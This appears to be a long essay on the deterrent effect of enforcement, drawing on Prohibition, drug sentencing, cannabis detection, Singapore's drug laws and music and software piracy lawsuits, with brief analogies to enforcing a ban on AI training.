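President Herbert Hoover appointed the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement to study how the laws were enforced. Most people called it the Wickersham Commission, after its chairman, George Wickersham. Its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) is the fullest account of how Prohibition worked.

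The federal Prohibition service had 1,512 enforcement officers in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930, when there was one for every 43,000 Americans. In 1925 the customs service had about 170 patrolmen for the Canadian and Mexican land borders together. The Eighteenth Amendment gave the states equal power to enforce the ban, and federal officials admitted that they could not succeed without the states' help. But New York repealed its own prohibition law in 1923, several other states followed, and many of the rest left enforcement to the federal government.

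The federal officers were often poorly paid and badly chosen. The government first required them to take a civil service examination in 1927, and 59% of those who took it failed. By June 1930 the service had made nearly 18,000 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for bribery, theft and similar causes. The Commission thought the true number of offenders was higher, because bribery is hard to discover.

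Smuggling shows how far such a force was from deterring the trade. According to the Commission, organizations that brought liquor in by sea could make a profit if one boatload in five got through. Suppose a load costs $1,000. For one landed load to pay for five, it must sell for at least $5,000, so the gain from landing it is $4,000. A smuggler whose load is seized loses the $5,000 he would have received. The penalty exceeds the gain only if

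p > $4,000 ÷ $5,000 = 80%

Seizures alone would thus have deterred the smugglers only if the authorities had caught more than four loads in five.

### Stills, sugar and home brewing

Illicit distilling overtook smuggling as the main source of supply. Federal officers seized 2,375 stills in 1913. In 1929 they seized about six times as many, and state and federal officers together seized more than twelve times as many. The Commission saw no sign that the number in operation had fallen. A large still soon paid for itself, and its owners promptly replaced it if officers destroyed it. They also paid their workers' fines, hired lawyers for them, supported the families of those in prison and rehired the men afterwards. Much of the penalty therefore fell on employers, who treated it as a running cost, rather than on the workers the police could catch.

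Industrial alcohol was the only part of the trade that the government controlled fairly well. Factories needed it, so the law allowed companies to make it but required them to add chemicals that made it undrinkable. Criminals bought this alcohol and removed the chemicals, and in the mid-1920s it was the largest source of illegal liquor. By 1930 fewer than thirty companies held permits to make it, in about fifty plants, and the government limited yearly production. Diversion fell, although the head of the Prohibition service still estimated it at nine million proof gallons in the year to June 1930, and a statistician estimated fifteen million. The Commission credited the better controls but noted that illicit distilling had become so cheap that criminals needed industrial alcohol less.

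The ingredients of illegal liquor remained legal during Prohibition. Production of corn sugar rose sixfold between 1919 and 1929, and most of it appears to have gone into illicit whisky. Malt syrup made home brewing easy. Sales of these ingredients gave many law-abiding farmers and manufacturers a financial interest in weak enforcement.

Almost anyone could make alcohol at home. A homemade still was enough to produce spirits, though poor ones. The Act's exception for "non-intoxicating" fruit juices made the law nearly unenforceable against home winemaking, because some courts let the jury in each case decide whether the wine was intoxicating. Officers could not detect most home production without searching houses, which angered the public. The Commission wrote of home production that "necessity seems to compel the virtual abandonment of efforts for effective enforcement".

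### The Increased Penalties Act of 1929

In March 1929 Congress passed the Increased Penalties Act, which raised the maximum penalty for a first offender who made or sold liquor from a $1,000 fine or six months in prison to a $10,000 fine, five years in prison or both. For repeat offenders the maximum sentence was already five years, so only the maximum fine rose, from $2,000 to $10,000. Wesley Jones, the senator who wrote the bill, said he wanted to reach rich bootleggers who were escaping with light fines and brief terms, according to the Manawatu Times' *REACHING AFTER BIG BOOTLEGGER* (1929). Time reported that the Senate passed the bill by 65 votes to 18.

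The Act set the same maximum penalty for a hip flask as for a shipload. Congress (1929) tried to soften this by instructing judges to "discriminate between casual or slight violations and habitual sales". But the five-year maximum also made every violation a felony, as Time's *PROHIBITION* pointed out. A minor first offence had previously been a misdemeanour.

The federal courts could not carry out the threat. They completed nearly eight times as many Prohibition prosecutions in 1930 as there were federal prosecutions of all kinds pending in 1914. In the crowded cities, prosecutors cleared the lists by letting defendants plead guilty to minor offences in return for light penalties. After the Act passed, prosecutors brought most minor cases by information, a charge that needs no grand jury, which made bargaining easier. Guilty pleas produced more than eight-ninths of the convictions in the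 year to June 1930. Juries also acquitted some well-known nightclub operators, and the Commission reported that these widely publicized cases had a bad effect on public opinion.

Across the country, 41.4% of people convicted in federal liquor cases that year received some prison time. In three congested urban districts the figures were 6.3%, 5.0% and 3.9%. Take the district at 5%. Even if every prisoner there had served the new maximum of five years, the average term per conviction would have been

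5% × 60 months = 3 months

A court that sent every first offender to prison for six months under the old law would have imposed twice as much. But almost all the sentences in some of the largest cities were small fines or very short terms.

State courts were sometimes even more lenient. In St. Louis in 1926, 670 prosecutions under a Missouri liquor law that matched the federal one led to nearly 490 convictions. Four people went to prison, none for more than 60 days, and judges suspended 93% of the fines.

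In other places, offenders faced a real threat of punishment. The number of federal prisoners serving more than a year rose from 5,268 in 1921 to about 14,000 in 1930, and liquor offenders made up about a third of those in the five main federal prisons. As a result, punishment depended more on where someone was arrested than on how serious the offence was. The Commission complained of "gross inequalities of sentence" under the 1929 Act, and called criminal prosecution in the overloaded courts a feeble deterrent. It described closing illegal premises by court order and destroying equipment as the most readily available methods, but thought that padlocking speakeasies and destroying small breweries had little effect.

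Supporters of the Act said it needed more time. Attorney General William Mitchell opposed a proposal by House members to limit penalties for small offenders to six months or $500 because, according to Time, he said nobody could yet tell whether the heavier penalties worked. A before-and-after comparison could not isolate the Act's effect, because the Act had been in force for less than two years when the Commission reported, the Depression began a few months after it passed, and the Prohibition service was hiring more officers. However, the Commission found good whisky for sale almost everywhere at prices that people of means could easily afford. Liquor should have been scarce and expensive if the threat of five years in prison had frightened many sellers out of the business.

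Most of the commissioners nonetheless opposed repeal. In his message on the report, Hoover (1931) praised their resolve to preserve the ban's gains, which in their view included the end of the saloon.

### How much people drank

Nobody recorded how much alcohol Americans drank under Prohibition. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, inferred it from deaths, mental hospital admissions and arrests, which tend to rise and fall with drinking. They measured how these figures related to consumption in years when alcohol was legal and sellers reported their sales, then applied that relationship to the Prohibition years. They estimated that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed back to 60 to 70% within several years.

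Each indicator of drinking is imperfect. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how readily police make them. Poisonous liquor can raise the death rate without any rise in drinking. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, fall soon after people stop drinking but can take years or decades to rise again, so they may understate the later recovery in consumption. Because several indicators moved in the same direction, the early fall and later rise in drinking are more credible than the exact percentages.

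It is harder to say how much of the fall the ban caused. Miron and Zwiebel found that people drank about as much just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition. This suggests that the ban was no longer holding consumption down by 1933, although poverty and changed habits could instead explain why drinking did not jump when it ended. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggested that black-market prices may not have risen much, since illegal sellers pay no taxes and ignore regulations. But Dills and Miron, in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, later compared states and estimated that constitutional Prohibition cut cirrhosis deaths by about 10 to 20%, while the earlier state bans had little effect.

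Federal law did not punish drinkers during Prohibition, so federal punishment of drinkers did not cause any fall in drinking. People drank less because liquor cost more, was harder to find or was no longer sold in saloons. Those who kept drinking took new risks. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisoning, fell by 11.6% in cities where alcohol became legal again.

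### Enforcement as a tax on drug dealers

Modern drug laws punish buyers as well, but American police and prisons still concentrate on sellers. *Risks and Prices*, a 1986 essay by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, gives the usual explanation of how this affects drug use. They argue that enforcement makes dealing riskier, and that dealers charge more to compensate, so buyers in effect pay a tax. Enforcement seldom removes drugs from the market for long, because dealers replace what the police seize. On this account, it reduces drug use only as far as it raises prices or makes sellers harder to find.

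The size of this tax depends on the prison time that a dealer can expect for each sale. Reuter and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 1990 that a street dealer in Washington, D.C. in the late 1980s had about a 22% chance of going to prison in a year of dealing. Suppose he would serve 18 months and makes 1,000 sales a year. His expected prison time for the year is

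22% × 18 months ≈ 4 months, or 120 days

That is about 0.12 days, or three hours, for each of the 1,000 sales. If he wants $100 for each day he expects to lose, he adds $12 to the price.

The chance that any one sale will put the dealer in prison is about 1 in 4,500, though his yearly risk looks alarming. Doubling the sentence would raise what he needs to charge per sale by another $12 if he weighed every month in prison equally, and by less if he discounts the future. A dealer who makes 5,000 sales at the same yearly risk needs to add only $2.40 to each. A growing market therefore reduces the amount that enforcement adds to the price of each sale, unless enforcement grows too. Reuter and Kleiman found that the size of the cocaine and marijuana markets hindered street-level enforcement, as did the small share of final sales made in public. Enforcement had done much more to restrict heroin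 use.

They also expected little from pursuing importers. A gram of cocaine might cost $15 when it enters the country and $100 on the street. If tougher border controls double the import price, and each dealer down the chain passes on only the extra $15, the street price rises by 15%. The argument depends on dealers passing on a fixed amount, because the street price would also double if they added a fixed percentage to what they paid. Many of a dealer's risks also come from other criminals, and the police have little influence over those. The RAND researchers estimated that a Washington dealer had about a 1.4% chance of being killed each year.

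The risks-and-prices account predicts that much tougher enforcement should make drugs noticeably more expensive. Between 1980 and the late 2000s the number of Americans in prison or jail for drug offences grew roughly tenfold, yet the prices of cocaine and heroin, adjusted for purity, fell by well over half. Prices might have fallen further without the increase in imprisonment. Economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated in 2004 that harsher punishment since the mid-1980s had made cocaine only 5 to 15% more expensive than it would otherwise have been.

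Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that increasing the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, even at the level of the trade that the police target. They warned that the studies are few and have serious problems. They accepted that prohibition itself keeps drugs far more expensive than they would be in a legal market. Both can be true because a ban raises sellers' costs by forcing them to work in secret, without contracts, advertising or large factories. Even modest enforcement is enough to impose those costs, and each further prison-year adds much less to them.

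Developments since that review have weakened the case for tougher enforcement. Traffickers in the United States have largely replaced heroin with fentanyl, a synthetic drug about fifty times as strong that needs no poppy fields. Researchers at RAND and Carnegie Mellon University found that the purity-adjusted price of powdered fentanyl fell by about half between 2016 and 2021. A stronger drug is easier to hide, because a smuggler can carry the same number of doses in a much smaller package. A ban on AI training faces a similar problem, because the computation needed to train a given model is falling.

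### What longer sentences buy

In 1986 Congress set mandatory minimum sentences for federal drug offences. A dealer caught with 500 grams of powder cocaine faced at least five years in prison, and one caught with five kilograms faced at least ten. Judges could no longer give the lenient sentences that had weakened the 1929 Act, though prosecutors could still choose the charge.

In *Mandatory Minimum Drug Sentences* (1997), Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues at RAND used a model of the cocaine market to estimate how much American consumption would fall if the government spent an extra $1 million in different ways. Longer sentences for dealers who would have been convicted anyway would cut consumption by about 13 kilograms. More arrests, prosecutions and ordinary sentences would cut it by about 27 kilograms, and treating heavy users would cut it by just over 100.

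The first two figures show that making punishment more certain works twice as well as making it more severe, for the same money. Prison is expensive, and dealers give less weight to the later years of a long sentence, though those years cost taxpayers as much as the first. Long sentences looked best only to a government that ignored costs more than a few years ahead, because the cost of imprisonment comes late.

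These figures come from a model, and the result for treatment depends on how many patients stop using cocaine heavily after treatment. The model also assumes that dealers pass the cost of enforcement on to buyers. Pollack and Reuter found little evidence that they do, so the figures for both kinds of enforcement are probably too high. That would weaken the case for long sentences further, but it leaves open whether more arrests are worth the money.

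### Growing cannabis indoors

Someone who grows cannabis at home doesn't have to meet a smuggler or a dealer, so the police lose their usual informants and undercover purchases. But indoor plants need strong light, and a 1,000-watt lamp that runs for 12 hours a day uses 360 kilowatt-hours a month. An average American household uses about 900 in total. Ten such lamps use as much electricity as four households, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat, so the police can look for the electricity use and the heat when they can't see the plants. One lamp over a few plants is hard to distinguish from an electric heater or a hot tub.

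A federal agent used both signs to investigate Danny Kyllo, whom he suspected of growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon. He obtained Kyllo's electricity records, which showed unusually high use. In January 1992, agents scanned the house from a parked car with a thermal imager, a camera that shows differences in heat. The roof over the garage and one wall were hotter than the rest of the building and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, the electricity records and informants' tips, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

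The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that the agents' thermal scan of the house was a search and required a warrant. The dissenters argued that the camera had measured only heat on the outside of the house. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that police need a warrant to use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home's interior that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The ruling may protect people less as such devices become common, and thermal cameras that attach to a phone are now sold to the public.

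After the decision, police could still obtain electricity bills, which American courts have generally treated as the power company's business records. Newer meters reveal more, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because the city collected the data to run its grid, not to find criminals.

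Surrey, British Columbia, went further and used electricity data to screen homes. The power company gave the city addresses with unusually high consumption, and inspectors visited them with police officers to look for dangerous wiring, a common fault in houses where people grow cannabis. Some of these households had innocent reasons for using so much power. In 2010 the province's Court of Appeal ruled that inspections without a warrant violated the Canadian constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Growers had meanwhile learned to bypass the meter and steal electricity. This keeps their consumption off the bill, but the power company can look for the theft by comparing what it supplies to a street with what the meters record.

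Electricity data is best at detecting the largest growers. It can raise p, the chance of being caught, a lot for someone with ten lamps but hardly at all for someone with one. The same holds for computers. Sixteen H100 chips running without a break would use as much power as 13 American homes.

### Singapore

Singapore punishes drug trafficking about as severely as any country. Since 1975 the death penalty has been mandatory for trafficking more than 15 grams of pure heroin, and similar limits apply to other drugs. Since 2013 judges can instead impose life imprisonment with caning on couriers whom prosecutors certify as having substantially helped to disrupt the trade. The law also makes conviction easier by presuming that anyone carrying more than two grams of heroin means to sell it, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

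The country also makes detection likely. Officers can require a suspected user to give a urine sample, and a positive test can lead to months in a compulsory rehabilitation centre. Released users must report for regular tests for up to five years, so those who go back to heroin are likely to be caught soon, much as drug offenders were in Hawaii's probation programme. People who relapse repeatedly face long prison terms. Citizens can be punished for drugs they took abroad. In the early 2020s the authorities arrested around 3,000 users a year in a population of nearly six million.

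Drug use in Singapore appears to be low, and the government gives much of the credit to the death penalty. But Singapore introduced executions together with drug tests, supervision, legal presumptions and tight border checks, and it is a small, rich island. It has never dropped one of these measures and kept the rest, so its history cannot show how much each contributes. Arrest figures are a weak measure of drug use, since they also rise when the police test more people.

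The Singapore government's best evidence comes from changes in the law for particular drugs. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the average amount of opium that traffickers carried fell by 66% in the four years after the country introduced the death penalty in 1990 for trafficking more than 1,200 grams. Traffickers also became less likely to carry more than 500 grams of cannabis after trafficking that amount became a capital offence. These findings suggest that traffickers know the law and respond to the threat of execution. Such marginal deterrence favours smaller consignments, but the findings do not show that less opium or cannabis reached Singapore, because couriers who stay below the limit can make more trips or share the load with others.

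Comparisons with other places suggest that the death penalty has less effect. Franklin Zimring, Jeffrey Fagan and David Johnson compared murder rates in Singapore with those in Hong Kong, a similar city that has executed nobody since 1966. Singapore's executions rose steeply in the early 1990s and later fell by about 95%, but murder rates in the two cities followed similar trends. Murder is often impulsive, so the result may not apply to drug trafficking, which people plan. Iran executed hundreds of people a year for drug offences in the early 2010s, yet it remained one of the main routes for Afghan opium and had one of the world's highest rates of opiate use. But Iran also shares a long border with Afghanistan and had nothing like Singapore's system of drug testing. In 2017 Iran's parliament raised the quantities that carry a death sentence, after officials had publicly conceded that the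 executions were not stopping the trade.

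## Copied music and software

Copying a song takes a few seconds on a computer the user already owns, while distilling whisky or growing cannabis indoors takes equipment, time and some skill. By the early 2000s tens of millions of Americans were copying music without permission over peer-to-peer networks, in which users download files directly from one another's computers.

Under American law, these people face penalties far out of proportion to the price of a song, which was about a dollar. Copyright owners can ask for statutory damages without proving that they lost anything, and a jury chooses an amount for each copied work, from $750 up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. The record companies could therefore try something close to Becker's scheme, a tiny chance of punishment with an enormous penalty, on a large part of the population.

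### The lawsuits of 2003 to 2008

The industry first sued the companies behind the networks. It sued Napster, the first popular one, in December 1999, and Napster shut down in 2001. Users moved to Kazaa, LimeWire and other programs. Suing the makers never worked for long because new programs were easy to write. A college student had created Napster in a matter of months, according to *RIAA v. The People*, a 2008 history of the campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). EFF is a digital-rights group that opposed the lawsuits, but its yearly counts are based on the industry's own announcements.

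In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) turned to suing users, announcing 261 lawsuits. Its investigators ran the same software as the users, searched for the record companies' songs and noted the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, of each person offering them. This was easy because sharing songs with strangers required making them visible. Finding each person's name was harder because only the internet provider knew it. At first the RIAA demanded names with subpoenas that no judge had to approve. A federal appeals court stopped this in December 2003, and from then on the companies sued an unnamed "John Doe" and asked the court to make the provider identify him.

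Record companies filed 5,460 suits against file sharers in 2004 and had filed 16,087 in total by the end of 2005. By 2008 they had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people. Most of those they sued paid between $3,000 and $11,000 to settle, because hiring a lawyer would have cost more. In December 2008 the RIAA said it would stop suing file sharers in large numbers.

The chance of a lawsuit was tiny. In early 2004 more than 20 million Americans were using file-sharing programs, by a survey estimate that EFF considers conservative. Dividing that year's lawsuits by the number of users gives

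5,460 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 0.027%, or about 1 in 3,700

With settlements of $3,000 to $11,000, the average user faced an expected penalty of 82 cents to $3 a year, the price of one to three songs in Apple's iTunes store. The companies sued only people who offered songs to others, so those people ran a higher risk. But even if only a quarter of users offered songs, their chance of a lawsuit was about 1 in 900 and their expected penalty was $3 to $12.

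Suppose a user saved $100 a year by copying. To deter him at a risk of 1 in 3,700, the penalty would have to exceed

$100 × 3,700 = $370,000

The statute allowed far more than that, up to $3.6 million for 24 songs. A 1 in 3,700 chance of losing that much is an expected loss of nearly $1,000 a year, which would have made copying a bad bargain for almost everyone if users could have paid. Most could not have paid even a small fraction of these sums, and the companies asked them for a few thousand dollars. EFF describes a sugar-mill worker in Minnesota, earning $21,000 a year, who could not afford the $4,000 that the RIAA wanted after her daughter downloaded some music.

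Record companies also accused innocent people. They sued a West Virginia woman who had died months before, and they accused a Massachusetts grandmother of using Kazaa, which did not run on her Macintosh. An RIAA spokesperson said that "when you go fishing with a driftnet, sometimes you catch a dolphin". Innocent people had the same reason to settle as guilty ones, but their payments gave no one a reason to stop copying. Nobody knows how many innocent people paid.

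### Two defendants who went before juries

Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a single mother in Minnesota, and Joel Tenenbaum, a graduate student in Boston, refused to settle. Investigators had found more than 1,700 music files in the folder that Thomas-Rasset shared on Kazaa, and the companies sued her over 24 of them. The history of her case is in the Eighth Circuit's *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (2012), the appeals court's ruling:

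| Decision | Damages per song | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First jury, October 2007 | $9,250 | $222,000 |
| Second jury, June 2009 | $80,000 | $1,920,000 |
| Trial judge, reducing the second award | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| Third jury, November 2010 | $62,500 | $1,500,000 |
| Trial judge, reducing the third award | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| Appeals court, September 2012 | $9,250 | $222,000 |

The judge threw out the first verdict because he had told the jurors that offering a song breaks the law even if no one downloads it. He found the second award shocking and cut it. The companies refused the smaller sum, which entitled them to a third trial, and after that trial the judge held that the Constitution allowed no more than $54,000. The appeals court held that Congress has wide latitude in setting such damages, and it restored the $222,000 the companies had asked for. EFF put this at well over 4,000 times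 the actual damage. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013.

In 2009, Tenenbaum's jury awarded $675,000, or $22,500 for each of 30 songs. The judge cut this to a tenth, but an appeals court set her decision aside in 2011, and the full award survived a second appeal in 2013. Tenenbaum's later bankruptcy cancelled the debt.

Juries under Prohibition were often reluctant to punish, but in these cases the jurors were willing and the trial judges were reluctant. Hardly any file sharers faced an award close to this size. Divided among 20 million users, the two awards together come to less than five cents per user.

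### Whether the lawsuits reduced copying

At first the lawsuits seemed to have a large effect. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,358 internet users late in 2003, and its *Sharp decline in music file swappers* reports that the share who said they downloaded music had halved since before the lawsuits. EFF gives the figures as 29% and 14%. Pew's researchers acknowledged that some people may have stopped admitting it. The research firm comScore, which recorded the programs running on people's computers, also found declines. According to InternetNews' *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads*, Grokster lost 59% of its users in the year to November 2003, but Kazaa, the leading program, lost only 15%. Total use therefore probably fell by much less than half.

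Part of the decline came before the RIAA sued anyone. InternetNews' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reports that two programs, Morpheus and iMesh, lost about 15% of their weekly visitors in early July 2003, just after the RIAA announced its plan. That week included Independence Day, which may explain some of the drop.

In *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) followed 2,056 of the 6,000 most active Kazaa users in 2003 and 2004. They observed what people shared instead of asking them, which avoids the problem with Pew's survey. Users shared less after the threats, and heavy sharers reacted differently from light ones, but a wide selection of music was still available. One person who keeps sharing a song can supply it to thousands of others, so the companies needed to deter nearly all sharers to make a song hard to find.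 Two related studies suggest that users paid attention to who was at risk. Adermon and Liang (2010), in *Piracy, Music and Movies*, report that these studies found sharing fell when the industry announced its lawsuits and rose again when it announced that only major offenders were in danger.

Any effect the lawsuits had did not last. BigChampagne, which monitored file-sharing networks for clients including record companies, found that traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. File sharing might have grown even more without the lawsuits, because fast internet connections were spreading at the same time. Researchers had no similar group of Americans whom the industry could not sue for comparison. In an April 2004 survey, 88% of children aged 8 to 18 said they believed such downloading was illegal, but 56% still did it, and they worried more about computer viruses than lawsuits.

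Users also found ways to lower their risk. Some kept downloading but stopped offering files, since the companies sued only people who offered them. Others moved to encrypted networks among friends, where investigators could not look. Many copied CDs for friends, and in 2007 the research firm NPD estimated that this copying accounted for 37% of all music consumption, more than file sharing did.

### Sweden, France and Japan

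A Swedish law gave economists a cleaner test. From 1 April 2009, it let copyright owners ask a court to order an internet provider to name the customer behind an IP address. It took effect during the widely reported trial of four men who ran The Pirate Bay, a popular file-sharing site. Adermon and Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which made no such change that year. They tracked total weekly internet traffic in all three countries because they reasoned that the law gave people no cause to change anything online except their file sharing.

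Swedish traffic fell by 40% on the first day. If file sharing made up about half of all traffic, as it did in Germany, then roughly four-fifths of file sharing stopped overnight. Norway and Finland saw no such drop. But Swedes soon resumed file sharing. Traffic was 22.5% lower than the comparison predicted in the first three months and 14.3% lower in the next three, and by the last months of the year the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), the published version of the study, reports that traffic fell by an average of 16% over six months and music sales rose by 36%. After that, both effects almost disappeared.

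They think weak enforcement is the likely reason. By the end of 2009 copyright owners had gone to court in only a few cases, all of which were under appeal, and no provider had yet handed over a name. Several providers had also announced that they would destroy the records linking customers to IP addresses. Swedes had apparently overestimated the risk and corrected their estimate within months. Adermon and Liang also raise the possibility that Swedes took up legal streaming faster than their neighbours did, so some of the returning traffic may have been lawful. But CD sales also fell back, which suggests that much of it was not.

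France relied on warnings. Under a 2009 law, known as HADOPI after the agency it created, file sharers got an email for a first offence and a registered letter for a second. After a third offence within a year, the agency could refer the case to a judge, who could suspend the person's internet account for up to a month. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales moved in step with the others until March 2009, and afterwards they were 22 to 25% higher than predicted from sales in the other countries.

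Punishment seems an unlikely cause, because sales rose while parliament was still debating the law, some seven months before it took effect and almost a year and a half before the agency sent its first warning. By the end of the study the agency had not penalized anyone. Danaher and colleagues believe that publicity about the law raised sales, and they found that people searched for "HADOPI" on Google most often in the months when sales pulled ahead. But anything else that changed in France that spring would look the same in their data. Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012), by a critic of the law, pointed to the iPhone as another explanation, since its owners bought their music from iTunes.

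Danaher and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by comparing kinds of music. Sales rose by 30% in genres that people often copied illegally, such as rap, and by only 7% in genres they seldom copied, such as classical and jazz. The difference fits their account, but these data came from only two record companies, and none of the genre estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The major record companies supplied the sales data, and the paper discloses that an industry body paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version.

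The French penalties turned out to be mild. In 2012 a court imposed the first one, a fine of €150, and in 2013 the government abolished suspension of internet access as a punishment. The law covered only peer-to-peer networks, so people could avoid even the warnings by using streaming or download sites.

Japan chose a heavier penalty. From October 2012, anyone who knowingly downloaded music from illegal sources risked up to two years in prison or a fine of two million yen, then about $25,000. Previously, they had faced only civil claims. Police could act only if the copyright owner complained. They still mainly pursued people who uploaded files, and there seem to have been no prosecutions for downloading alone in the following years. Japanese music revenue fell by almost 17% in 2013, according to IFPI, the record companies' international trade group. This is weak evidence about the law, since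 CD sales were declining and smartphones were destroying a large Japanese trade in music for older mobile phones. Nobody appears to have compared Japan with similar countries, as economists did for Sweden and France.

### Internet providers as enforcers

Internet providers knew their customers' names, the one piece of information that copyright owners lacked, and could easily punish customers by disconnecting them. American record companies therefore tried to make providers pay for their customers' infringements, which would have given providers a strong reason to disconnect repeat offenders. A large provider can also pay damages that no household could.

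In 2018 more than 50 record companies sued Cox Communications, which has about six million subscribers. A firm working for the copyright owners had sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, each giving the IP address of a customer who was apparently sharing music illegally. Cox warned these customers, then suspended their service until they responded, and disconnected them after 13 notices. According to Advanced Television's *US Supreme Court* (2026), the companies complained that Cox had failed to act on thousands of notices. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion for infringement of more than 10,000 works, or a little under $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out the amount in 2024 but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

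The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2026. *Knowledge Is Not Enough* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the majority held that a provider is not liable merely because it knows its customers are infringing copyright. The provider must intend its service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the provider encouraged it or offered a service tailored to it. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged infringement. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the majority's rule too narrow and would have allowed other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

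Cox had argued that the record companies' position would cut thousands of innocent people off the internet. A provider can see which account broke the law, but not which member of the household did it. But providers now have much less to lose by ignoring notices, so customers have less to fear. Copyright owners have since dropped similar cases against other providers, and Van der Sar, in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*, reports that the provider RCN calls the case against it the last one. The ruling interprets existing law, so Congress could still order providers to act.

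### Companies that copy software

Software makers faced the same problem with home users but had much more success against businesses. If a company installs one paid copy of a program on 50 computers, comparing its purchase receipts with the programs on its machines will reveal the shortfall. Large software makers' contracts give them the right to make this comparison, and a customer who fails the audit usually has to buy the missing licences and may also owe back payments. A company also has assets to lose, and its staff know about the copying.

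The software industry's trade group, BSA, pays employees for information about unlicensed software at work. It has invited such reports for years, and in 2007 it raised its maximum reward in the United States to $1 million. After a report, BSA typically asks the company to audit itself and pay. The reward depends on the size of the settlement, so most informants can expect far less than the maximum.

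A simple example shows why informants make such a difference. Suppose a company saves $25,000 by using unlicensed software, ten employees know about it, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A penalty of about $140,000, which many companies could pay, is then enough to deter. If a reward raises each employee's chance of reporting to 5%, the company's risk of being reported rises to 40%, and a penalty of $63,000 is enough. There may be no one to report a person who copies a program at home. Rewards for reporting illegal AI training would have the same limit, since they could encourage a company's staff to report it but would not help catch a person working alone.

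The best-known figures on unlicensed software come from BSA itself. Its 2018 survey, the latest to cover the whole world, estimated that 37% of the software on personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed, with a commercial value of $46 billion. The rate was 15% in the United States and about 90% in the countries with the highest rates. BSA benefits from a high figure, and the commercial value is not the same as lost sales, because many users would have gone without the program or chosen a free one. The survey also does not separate companies from households, so it cannot show how much of the difference between countries comes from audits and rewards rather than income. The case for audits depends more on the reasoning above than on measured results.

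Software makers have since relied less on the law. Many now sell subscriptions to programs that regularly check with the maker's servers whether the customer has paid. Skilled people can still disable such checks, but ordinary users no longer get a working copy by borrowing a friend's disk.

### Cheap legal music

Copying declined in many countries after 2010, long after the American lawsuits had ended. An obvious alternative to deterrence as an explanation is that legal music became cheaper and easier to get. Legal sales alone had not been enough to stop copying. Apple had sold songs for 99 cents since 2003, yet IFPI estimated in 2008 that people downloaded 20 songs illegally for every one they bought. Streaming services such as Spotify, which opened to the public in Sweden in late 2008, offered nearly unlimited music for a flat monthly fee, or free with advertisements.

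In a 2010 survey that Adermon and Liang report, Swedes who had cut back on illegal downloading cited Spotify more often than the new law. Of the 216 respondents, who could name several reasons, 56% named Spotify, 34% the law and 25% better legal services in general. The 34% could be too low, because people may not like to admit that a threat worked on them.

Norway offers better evidence because it waited until 2013 to make it easier for copyright owners to pursue file sharers. The polling firm Ipsos estimated that Norwegians copied about 1.2 billion songs without permission in 2008 and 210 million in 2012. These figures depend on what people told interviewers, but a fall of more than 80% is too large to be explained by faulty memories. Streaming became popular in Norway during those years.

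Threats may still have helped streaming grow. Adermon and Liang found that digital music sales in Sweden stayed high after file sharing recovered, and they suggest that the law pushed people to try legal services, which they then kept using. In a survey two months after the law took effect, almost half of the people who had cut down on file sharing because of it said they now used free streaming services. A brief scare can have a lasting effect if people who give up the illegal product find a good legal one. Otherwise, they have reason to go back once they notice that nobody is getting caught.

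The record companies also did better by selling music than by suing over copying. Their worldwide revenue fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010. By 2024 it had recovered to almost $30 billion, before adjusting for inflation, and more than two-thirds of that came from streaming.

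## Unlicensed radio and television

American regulators have struggled twice to stop unlicensed broadcasting, first with millions of two-way radios in the 1970s and then with a much smaller number of illegal FM stations. It should be one of the easier offences to stop, because anyone with a directional antenna can follow a transmitter's signal to its source, whereas copying a CD for a friend leaves investigators almost nothing to find.

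### Citizens band radio

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio, created a radio service for the general public in 1945. It attracted few users until 1958, when the FCC added frequencies that worked with cheaper equipment. The new frequencies became citizens band, or CB, a short-range voice service for businesses, families and emergencies. Users needed a licence but did not have to show a need for one. From 1965 the FCC also forbade idle conversation, to keep the channels free for necessary messages.

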